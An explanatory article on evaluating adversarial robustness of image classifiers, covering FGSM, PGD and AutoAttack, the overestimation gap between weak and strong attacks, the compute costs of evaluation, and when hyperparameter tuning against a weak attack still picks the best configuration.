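# Tuning defences against a weak attack and testing them against a strong one

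## What are weak and strong attacks, and what does robust accuracy measure?

Adversarial machine learning studies deliberate attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Much of it deals with inputs altered slightly so that a trained model gets them wrong. To test a defence, researchers attack it themselves and count how often they fail, so the result depends on how hard they try. A weak attack is fast but searches little, so it misses many inputs that would fool the model. A strong attack is slower or better adapted to the model, and it finds more of these inputs. Researchers usually use weak attacks while adjusting a defence and a strong one for the results they publish.

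An input altered in this way is an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) presented the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture with both labels. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, so the two versions look the same to a person.

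The pattern works because each pixel moves in whichever direction raises the classifier's error, and these small changes add up. For a linear model with $n$ weights of average size $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the right direction moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. An image has thousands of inputs, so $n$ is large and even a tiny $\epsilon$ can move the output a lot. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

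### The threat model and the budget

An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one. The makers of a malware detector, for instance, may worry only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

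For images, the usual limit on an attacker's capabilities is a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. Researchers mostly measure this change with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, so each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may go up or down by at most 8. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives 8/255 as the typical choice for papers that test only one budget. Some papers write it as ε = 8.

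A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Away from the ends of the scale, each number has 17 permitted values, which makes roughly 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted images. Nobody can check them all, so every attack on an ordinary network is a search that leaves most of them untried.

The ℓ∞ budget is also artificial. Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly, since real attackers can rotate an image or put a sticker on a sign. They defend it as a minimum test because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

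*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) rejects artificial limits on the attacker's computing time. If adversarial examples take one second to find for one defence and ten seconds for another, the second defence is no more robust. On this view, a weak attack is a rougher measurement of the same quantity that a strong attack measures, rather than a model of an attacker with little time.

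### One step or several

Most attacks on image classifiers use gradients. During training, the gradient of the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse) shows how to change the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image, which shows how to change the image to raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, does this once:

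$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the attacked input, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $\nabla_x L$. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full ε.

Against a linear classifier, no attack within the same budget does more damage than FGSM, because the gradient points the same way everywhere and a single step reaches the worst permitted input. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1). In a neural network, the gradient changes from place to place, but FGSM computes it only at the starting point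 before jumping to the edge of the budget.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and reads the gradient again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The input after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of permitted changes, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any value outside the budget around the original $x$ back to the nearest permitted value. PGD-k means PGD with $k$ steps. It usually starts from a random point inside the budget and takes roughly $k$ times as much computation as FGSM.

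A classifier with two inputs is enough to show the difference. Let its score be

$$s(x_1, x_2) = 1.2 - x_1 - 0.2\,x_2 + x_1 x_2$$

and let it answer correctly whenever $s$ is positive. The original input is (0, 0), with a score of 1.2, and the attacker may change each coordinate by at most 1. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker wants to push $s$ below zero. At (0, 0) the score falls if either coordinate increases. FGSM therefore jumps to (1, 1), where the score is 1.0, and the attack fails.

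PGD with a step size of 0.5, started at (0, 0) for simplicity, goes like this:

| Steps taken | Input | Score | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.20 | both coordinates up |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.85 | $x_1$ up, $x_2$ down |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.20 | $x_1$ up, $x_2$ down |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | −0.20 | the classifier is wrong |

The product term $x_1 x_2$ causes the turn. Raising $x_2$ lowers the score while $x_1$ is below 0.2 and raises it once $x_1$ is above 0.2. PGD detects this change when it computes its second gradient. The third step would have taken $x_1$ to 1.5, but the projection brought it back to 1. A researcher who tested this input with FGSM or PGD-2 would have counted it as safe.

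The same thing happens on real models for some test images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The same network scored 56.1% under FGSM at ε = 8, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The overestimation gap is the difference between a model's accuracy under a weak attack and its accuracy under a strong one, here 10.3 percentage points between FGSM and PGD-20.

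Even an attack with many steps can overestimate a defence's robust accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one CIFAR-10 defence scored 51.31% under PGD-50, which is a strong attack compared with FGSM, but only 42.43% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that many researchers use for final evaluation.

### Why the result is an upper bound

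All these percentages are robust accuracies. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is the share of all samples that the model classifies correctly and the attacker cannot turn into adversarial examples. But a researcher only observes that a particular attack failed on a sample, which doesn't prove that every attack would fail.

If an attack finds one permitted change that fools the model, the model is not robust on that input. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the model is robust, because the attack may have searched in the wrong place, as FGSM did at (1, 1). For the inputs tested, measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attack.

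Mądry and colleagues give an example where the bound was far too high. An earlier paper by Uri Shaham and colleagues had tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.

Ordinary test accuracy has random error, which goes in both directions and shrinks as the test set grows. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) separates the true adversarial risk, which is the expected loss under the worst permitted change to each input, from the surrogate risk measured with a given attack. The surrogate risk is biased downwards, and more test data does not reduce that bias, so even a million test images would only give a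 very precise estimate of the surrogate risk.

A second attack can help. Suppose attack A fools a model on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and attack B fools it on images 4 to 7. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. But an attacker can use whichever works on the image at hand, and only images 8, 9 and 10 survive both, so the better estimate is 30%. In symbols, let $r_a(x)$ be 1 if the model is still right on input $x$ under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then

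$$\operatorname*{mean}_x\ \min_a\ r_a(x)\ \le\ \min_a\ \operatorname*{mean}_x\ r_a(x)$$

The left side takes the worst result for each input, and the right side takes the result of the single most successful attack. Adding an attack can only reduce the number of inputs that survive every attack, so the worst-case figure either falls or stays the same, and it remains an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. All the attacks must stay within the same threat model.

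Running several attacks lowers the measured robust accuracy much more on some defences than on others. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and ran it on dozens of published defences. On a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues' paper, the best single attack left accuracy at 44.28%, and the worst case over all four was 44.04%. On a defence by Xiao and colleagues, whose paper had reported 52.4%, the four attacks left accuracy at 79.28%, 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44%, and the worst case over all four was 18.50%. The model's accuracy on unaltered images was also 79.28%, so the first attack caused no new errors. The most successful attack was the only one that uses no gradients. By the criteria of Carlini and colleagues, that is strong evidence of gradient obfuscation,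 which means that the model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though inputs that fool the model still exist.

A lower bound on robust accuracy needs a mathematical proof that no permitted change fools the model on a given input. Where a lower bound exists, the true robust accuracy lies between it and the accuracy measured under attack. Croce and Hein report a model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.64 percentage points. Few models have both bounds, because the proof methods mostly work on networks designed for them. In 2020 those networks could not compete with the best unproven defences on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. Most of the defences that people compare have only an upper bound.

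### Attacks inside training

The most durable defence uses attacks as teaching material. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs that the training program generates as it goes. Mądry and colleagues write it as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is an attack, which searches for the permitted change δ to a given input that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part is ordinary training, which searches for weights θ that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data ($\mathbb{E}$ means the average). In practice, the program attacks each image in a batch using the current weights, updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images, and repeats this with the next batch. Each batch needs new attacks because the model has changed.

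Danskin's theorem justifies the update by showing that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst δ gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked inputs fall steadily. They used PGD-7 as the inner attack on CIFAR-10.

The attack used during training may also miss the worst δ. Training then reduces the loss at the points the attack found but doesn't directly reduce it at the points the attack missed.

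### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in the access they need. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target model. In a query-based attack, the attacker uses the model's outputs on earlier inputs to choose the next ones. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "black-box" for attackers who know little or nothing beyond what they learn from queries, and "gray-box" for cases in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights.

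Researchers mostly test defences with white-box attacks, following the old security principle that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well as one who knows less, and this was true for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. White-box PGD-7 reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack reduced accuracy to 64.2% when transferred from an independently trained copy of the network, and had almost no effect when transferred from a copy without adversarial training, leaving accuracy at 86.0%.

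Query-based attacks are slow, but they are a useful cross-check because they don't depend on the model's gradients. Uesato and colleagues ran one called SPSA, which estimates an attack direction from pairs of nearby queries, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. This suggests that PGD missed little that SPSA could find on this kind of model, though it doesn't prove that the 47% figure is correct.

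### Three uses of an attack, and the question they raise

Researchers use attacks at three stages of building a defence by adversarial training: to generate training examples, to choose the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) and the checkpoint (the saved version of the model to keep), and to measure the robustness they report. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM at all three stages, so their procedure could not reveal adversarial examples that FGSM misses. They trained on a mixture of ordinary and FGSM images, decided how long to train by tracking the error on attacked validation images, and reported that the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

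Later work tends to use a stronger attack for the final evaluation. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) trains with PGD, sets aside 10% of the training data for validation under attack, and evaluates mainly with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, kept 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for validation and included AutoAttack in their comparison of the finished models. To save compute during tuning, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, train candidate settings against attacks that take little compute to predict how the same settings would do with attacks that take more.

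At that middle stage, a weak attack can lead to a mistake that the final report does not show. A strong final attack corrects the published accuracy of the chosen model, but it cannot recover a better model that the developer discarded weeks earlier. Suppose configuration A scores 52% under the weak attack and configuration B scores 50%, so the developer keeps A. If the strong attack would give A 46% and B 44%, both early scores were too high, but the choice was still right. If it would give A 40% and B 45%, the developer has discarded the more robust model, and the final report will correctly list 40%. When does the configuration that looks best under a weak attack remain the best under a strong one, and what makes the two attacks rank configurations differently?

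## Why not use the strong attack at every stage?

A developer who used the strong attack at every stage would not need to check whether a weak one ranks configurations correctly, but some stages would then take too much computation. On a good defence, AutoAttack needs more than a hundred times as many gradient evaluations per image as PGD-10. That is too many for generating training examples or for checking a model after every epoch (one pass through the training data). Choosing once among finished models this way is slow but feasible. Most of the computation comes from running four attacks in a row, each included because plain PGD fails on some models.

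### The four attacks

Croce and Hein blamed PGD's failures on its fixed step size and on the loss it maximises. They also blamed researchers for relying on a single kind of attack.

The first component, APGD-CE, adjusts the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. No fixed step size works everywhere. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Mustafa and colleagues, PGD left accuracy at 17.04% with steps of ε/10 and at 4.39% with steps of 2ε. On Mądry and colleagues' model the smaller steps worked better, leaving accuracy at 44.93%, compared with 46.46% for the larger ones. APGD (Auto-PGD) starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole budget, and carries part of each move over into the next. In a run of 100 steps it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the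 loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

Switching from fixed-step PGD to APGD strengthened the attack only slightly on average. Over 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average accuracy was 54.84% under the most successful fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. Changing the loss as well lowered the average to 48.53%.

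PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A classifier computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits. If three classes have logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, $p_y$ is about 0.87 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the model's decisions unchanged, but the probabilities of the wrong classes drop to $e^{-200}$ or less, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

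A CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues had 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. APGD-CE lowered this only to 79.67%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack made PGD far more effective.

AutoAttack's second component therefore runs APGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{c - w}{t_1 - t_3}$$

$c$ is the logit of the correct class, $w$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. In the example the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change it because the factor cancels. According to Croce and Hein's notes on the software, the standard version has used a targeted form of this attack, APGD-T, since August 2020. APGD-T aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each. On a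 defence by Zhang and Xu, the untargeted form reduced accuracy to 49.40%, and the targeted form reduced it to 37.54%.

FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, searches for the smallest change that alters the classification and succeeds if that change fits inside a fixed budget, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss inside the budget. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current point and moves towards the nearest point on that boundary. It needs gradients of the logits but not of a loss, so a saturated loss hampers it less than it hampers PGD. FAB reduced the accuracy of a defence by Kim and Wang to 35.41%, while APGD-CE reduced it to 56.64%.

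Square Attack is for models whose gradients are useless to an attacker. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the model's output closer to an error. It may try up to 5,000 changes per image. It was the most effective component against the defence by Xiao and colleagues described earlier.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 models without random components, mostly from papers at leading conferences. They measured lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of the models, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and more than 30 for eight. The largest fall was from 64.25% to zero, for an MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues. The only model that did not score lower, by Qin and colleagues, reached 52.84%, compared with a published 52.81%. Qin and colleagues had attacked it with a version of PGD that used 180 restarts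 of 200 steps, which takes much more computation than AutoAttack. Croce and Hein also ran nine evaluations of randomised defences, using an adapted version of AutoAttack. All nine results were below the published figures, seven by more than 10 points.

The order of the defences changed too, which matters more for tuning than the size of the falls. These are five of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255:

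| Defence | Published | APGD-CE alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang (one of two models) | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |
| Pang and colleagues (one of two models) | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% |

Zhang and Xu's model had the highest published accuracy of the 25 models but came 17th under AutoAttack. The model with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE came last. Improving an attack's step size is therefore not enough to make it reliable for comparing models. Because these are different defences rather than different settings of one defence, the results don't show how often a tuning run picks the wrong setting.

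All this describes the field in 2020. Developers soon began to run AutoAttack or something similar before publishing, and the gaps shrank. In the list that Croce and Hein kept for a while afterwards, the published and AutoAttack figures for several newer defences match to two decimal places. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, adopted AutoAttack as its standard evaluation in October 2020. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, from September 2026, still calls it the leaderboard's standard tool.

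### Counting the cost

AutoAttack runs its components in order and passes on only the images that have survived so far. For an image that survives all four, the count looks like this:

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 10 | 10 |
| APGD-CE, 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| APGD-T, 9 targets × 100 steps | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, 9 targets × 100 steps | 900 | about 1,800 |
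| Square Attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| AutoAttack in total | 1,900 | about 7,800 |

A forward pass computes the model's output for one input. A gradient evaluation needs a backward pass through the network as well.

Images that an early attack breaks need far fewer passes, which lowers the average. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, counted the passes on a CIFAR-10 model that kept 67.73% accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack took an average of 1,322 gradient evaluations and 5,344 forward passes per image, or 132 and 534 times as many as PGD-10. Square Attack must account for about 3,400 of those forward passes, since roughly 68% of the images reach it and almost all of them use all 5,000 queries.

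Dropping images once the attack has succeeded on them saves the least computation on the best defences, so the configurations a developer most wants to keep take the most computation to test. Pan and colleagues report averages ranging from 626 gradient evaluations on a CIFAR-100 model with 31.13% robust accuracy to 1,431 on a CIFAR-10 model with 73.71%.

Now take a tuning run of 200 configurations. Suppose each one trains for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the developer sets aside another 1,000 images for validation. With 1,322 gradient evaluations per image for AutoAttack, the totals are:

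| Use of the attack | Images attacked | Gradient evaluations, PGD-10 | Gradient evaluations, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among the 200 finished models | 200,000 | 2 million | 264 million |
| Choosing a checkpoint after every epoch | 40 million | 400 million | 53 billion |
| Generating the training examples | 2 billion | 20 billion | 2.6 trillion |

The AutoAttack figures for checkpoints and training are somewhat too high, because models early in training are easy to fool and most images would drop out of the attack quickly. But the rows differ by factors of 200 and 50, and correcting the figures would not change those factors much.

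Running AutoAttack on 200 finished models is manageable. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) timed the attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a WideResNet-28-10, a common mid-sized network. It took 2,449 seconds on one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card. At that speed, 200 finished models would take 5.7 days on one card, or a day on eight. Checking every model after every epoch would take one card just over three years. Judging by the time the paper reports for APGD-CE, PGD-10 would need roughly 25 minutes for the finished models and three and a half days for the checks after every epoch.

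Larger models make even the top row impractical for many groups. Pan and colleagues put the time needed to evaluate the two leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at about 115 and 177 hours on a single Nvidia V100. Two hundred evaluations at 115 hours each would take 2.6 years.

The main argument against using the strong attack in training may be that it would help little, rather than that it takes more compute. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained with PGD-10 and found that more steps brought no significant improvement. They also warn that training with fewer than seven steps often produces models with obfuscated gradients unless the developer takes special care. If more steps of the same attack add little, there is little reason to expect that running four attacks in a row would justify a hundredfold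 increase in compute, though nobody seems to have run the experiment.

### How developers divide the work

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust models to find out which ingredients of adversarial training matter, so they had to save computation somewhere. They trained two models for each setting. Throughout training, they measured robust accuracy with PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images and kept each model's best checkpoint, because robust accuracy on unseen images can decline late in training. They also used PGD-40 to choose between the two models. They ran the strong attack only after making that choice, on the full test set.

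Their final suite ran APGD on both losses, with five restarts each, and MultiTargeted, which aims at particular wrong classes, with ten restarts of 200 steps. They describe it as a mixture of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, although the sequence they list omits FAB and Square Attack. The omission made little difference on these models. Their largest network scored 65.87% in their own evaluation and 65.88% in Croce and Hein's.

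One of their results shows how the earlier stage could have misled them. They trained a network of the same size with MART, a loss function that treats correctly and wrongly classified examples differently. It scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under the final suite, well below their best network. A longer run of PGD might not have exposed the problem, since Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss tends to level off after a few steps.

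Brooks and colleagues used three attacks of increasing strength in their 2025 comparison of training methods. They chose which checkpoint to keep by its accuracy on 1,024 validation images altered by PGD-20, used APGD-CE to pick the most robust model from each hyperparameter sweep, and used AutoAttack for the final evaluation. They also shortened training for the slowest method, DyART, which tries to push each image further from the nearest decision boundary. Each candidate got 25 epochs of ordinary training and three of DyART, and they then retrained the ten best for 200 epochs.

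In the final comparison, AutoAttack reversed the ranking from APGD-CE. Under APGD-CE, a simpler relative of DyART scored 49.26% and DyART scored 33.52%. Under AutoAttack, the simpler method scored 0.13% and DyART scored 33.24%. A developer who tested only with APGD-CE would have preferred the wrong method by almost 16 points, even though APGD-CE is the first component of AutoAttack.

### Cheaper strong attacks

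Many researchers use a reduced version of AutoAttack even for their final results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, uses a quarter of the test images and cuts the attack from 100 steps to 40, citing limited computing resources. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) keeps all four components but attacks only 1,024 validation images. Cutting steps can bias the measured accuracy upwards. Using fewer images adds only random error, but with 1,024 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, more than the difference between many competing configurations. Comparing the configurations on the same images helps.

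Melis and colleagues looked for components that could go. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the attack success rate and running time after each component. On two of their four models, at ε = 8/255, they found:

| Components run so far | WideResNet-28-10, adversarially trained | Xiao and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6% (74 s) | 64.3% (22 s) |
| + APGD-T | 32.2% (556 s) | 75.6% (193 s) |
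| + FAB | 32.2% (1,258 s) | 75.6% (359 s) |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% (2,449 s) | 86.5% (672 s) |

On the WideResNet, FAB and Square Attack took 77% of the time and found no new adversarial examples. Results were much the same on the other two adversarially trained models. On Xiao and colleagues' defence, which has obfuscated gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate by 11 points. Melis and colleagues recommend the two APGD attacks for ordinary robust models and the full set where a developer suspects obfuscation. This advice is sensible for a model of a familiar type but less helpful in a tuning run, where the developer may not know which of 200 configurations has useless gradients. As a precaution, the developer could run Square Attack on each configuration with a small sample of images, which would take little compute.

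Pan and colleagues also built a replacement, the Constraint Relaxation (CR) Attack. It begins with PGD and then targets the most promising wrong classes. For the first ten of every 30 steps, it lets the search exceed the perturbation budget ε by up to the current step size, then brings it back within the budget. This detour is meant to help the search reach a good point inside the budget. The attack clips every candidate to the true ε before testing it, so the examples it returns stay within the threat model. It allows five restarts, but after the first it samples only images on which it came close to fooling the model.

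Pan and colleagues tested CR Attack on 105 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It left lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of them, with 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes on average. The differences in accuracy are mostly small. For example, one model had 67.73% accuracy under AutoAttack and 67.55% under CR Attack, which fooled it on every image that AutoAttack did and on 18 more. Pan and colleagues then reran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 different random seeds, and it failed on ten of them in every run.

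The attack probably saves compute by trying fewer target classes, retrying only the near misses and leaving out Square Attack, rather than by relaxing the budget. When Pan and colleagues removed that relaxation and left everything else alone, accuracy on the most robust CIFAR-10 model rose from 73.59% to 73.71%, exactly AutoAttack's figure. So the rest of the design could match AutoAttack on that model without the relaxed budget.

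Other replacements offer smaller savings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA, an attack that ran 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on leading RobustBench models, with no loss of accuracy in the estimate. *SDM* (2026) presents an attack that needs 15–20% as much computation as AutoAttack and is on average 0.25% less effective. None has displaced AutoAttack so far. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares fast methods of adversarial training, reports PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps, treats AutoAttack as the rigorous standard and adds CR Attack as a supplementary measure.

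CR Attack would already reduce the computation needed for tuning substantially. It averaged 62 gradient evaluations per image on the model where AutoAttack needed 1,322. At that rate, choosing among the 200 finished models would take about 12 million gradient evaluations instead of 264 million, and checking every epoch would take 2.5 billion, about six times as many as PGD-10. But CR Attack follows gradients throughout, and Pan and colleagues tested it on leaderboard models that had already been through AutoAttack. The configurations in a new tuning run have not been screened this way, so one like Xiao and colleagues' defence could still pass CR Attack.

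## When does tuning against a weak attack carry over to a strong one?

A weak attack leads to the right choice when it overestimates every good candidate by about the same amount. To make this exact, let $W(h)$ be the robust accuracy of configuration $h$ under the weak attack and $S(h)$ its robust accuracy under the strong one, both on the same images. The overestimation gap is

$$g(h) = W(h) - S(h)$$

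Suppose a developer picks configuration $a$ with the weak attack and would have picked $b$ with the strong one. The selection loss is the strong-attack accuracy that the developer gives up, $S(b) - S(a)$. Replacing each $S$ with $W - g$ gives

$$S(b) - S(a) = \big[g(a) - g(b)\big] - \big[W(a) - W(b)\big]$$

The developer picked $a$ because it had the highest accuracy under the weak attack, so $W(a) - W(b)$ cannot be negative. Dropping it can only make the right side larger:

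$$S(b) - S(a) \le g(a) - g(b)$$

If all configurations have the same gap, the right side is zero, and the configuration chosen using the weak attack does as well as any other against the strong one. This holds even if the weak attack overestimates each configuration's robustness by 20 points.

In the earlier example of a wrong choice, configurations A and B scored 52% and 50% under the weak attack but 40% and 45% under the strong one. Their gaps were therefore 12 and 5 points, which makes the bound 7 points. The actual loss is 5 points, because A's 2-point lead under the weak attack offsets part of the difference between the gaps.

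Tuning against a weak attack picks the wrong configuration only if the gap between weak-attack and strong-attack accuracy varies across configurations, and even then not always. Two configurations change order under the strong attack only if their gaps differ by more than their weak-attack accuracies do. Suppose three configurations score 30%, 40% and 50% under the weak attack, with gaps of 2, 4 and 6 points. They score 28%, 36% and 44% under the strong attack, so their order stays the same.

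The developer can also bound the loss after choosing a configuration. If the strong attack includes the weak one, as AutoAttack includes APGD-CE, no gap can be negative. The loss is then at most $g(a)$, the gap of the chosen configuration, which the developer can measure with a single run of the strong attack. This bound may be high. In the comparison by Brooks and colleagues, a method with a gap of 49.13 points scored higher under APGD-CE than DyART, whose gap was 0.28 points, and the selection loss was 33.11 points.

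When the gap between scores under the two attacks is small, the developer can find the best configuration with little extra compute. If the chosen configuration scores 46% under the strong attack, no candidate that scored below 46% under the weak attack can beat it, so the developer needs to run the strong attack only on candidates that scored above 46%.

### What a high correlation can hide

Most studies report how well two attacks' rankings of the configurations agree, and few report the selection loss. A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both attacks rank the configurations the same way and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. It describes agreement across the whole set, although a developer keeps only one configuration.

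Suppose two attacks rank 1,000 configurations in the same order, except that the configuration ranked first under the weak attack ranks last under the strong one. The rank correlation is still 0.994, but a developer who tunes against the weak attack will pick the configuration that does worst against the strong one.

This case is less contrived than it looks, because tuning searches for the highest $W$, and $W = S + g$. A configuration can have the highest $W$ by being robust or by having a large gap. The more configurations the developer tries, the more likely one of them has an unusually large gap.

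A low correlation can be just as misleading, by making tuning against the weak attack look more harmful than it is. If all the candidates score within half a point of each other under the strong attack, the weak attack may rank them almost at random, but even the worst choice is at most half a point below the best.

### Architectures trained against PGD

The closest agreement comes from a study of neural architecture search, which automates the choice of a network's layout. *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents NAS-RobBench-201, a benchmark built from 6,466 architectures. They differ in a small repeated block with six connections, each carrying one of five operations, such as a 3 × 3 convolution, average pooling or no signal.

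Wu and colleagues trained every architecture against PGD-7 with ε = 8/255 for 50 epochs, three times on each of three image datasets. The training took about 107,000 GPU hours. They then tested the networks with FGSM and PGD-20. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the rank correlation between the networks' results under the two attacks was 0.998.

As the example of the thousand configurations shows, that figure alone doesn't rule out a bad choice at the top. But Wu and colleagues also ran searches on the benchmark, which come close to measuring the selection loss. They ran each search algorithm 100 times and let it look up 150 architectures per run. Local search, which repeatedly moves to a better neighbouring architecture, averaged 48.1% under PGD-20 whether FGSM or PGD guided it. The architecture with the highest average robust accuracy in the benchmark scored 48.2%. The search algorithm mattered more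 than the attack, since random search reached only 47.1% with either attack.

The gap between FGSM and PGD-20 was nearly the same for all the good architectures. It shrank for the worse ones, which other search methods had selected:

| Architecture | FGSM | PGD-20 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average robust accuracy | 53.7% | 48.2% | 5.5 |
| Local search guided by FGSM | 53.5% | 48.1% | 5.4 |
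| Random search guided by FGSM | 52.1% | 47.1% | 5.0 |
| NASI | 41.0% | 37.9% | 3.1 |
| AdvRush | 35.2% | 33.0% | 2.2 |
| DARTS | 21.5% | 21.3% | 0.2 |

The gap varies considerably across the whole table, but it grows more slowly than FGSM accuracy, so the architectures stay in the same order. Among the architectures a developer might keep, the gap varies by about half a point.

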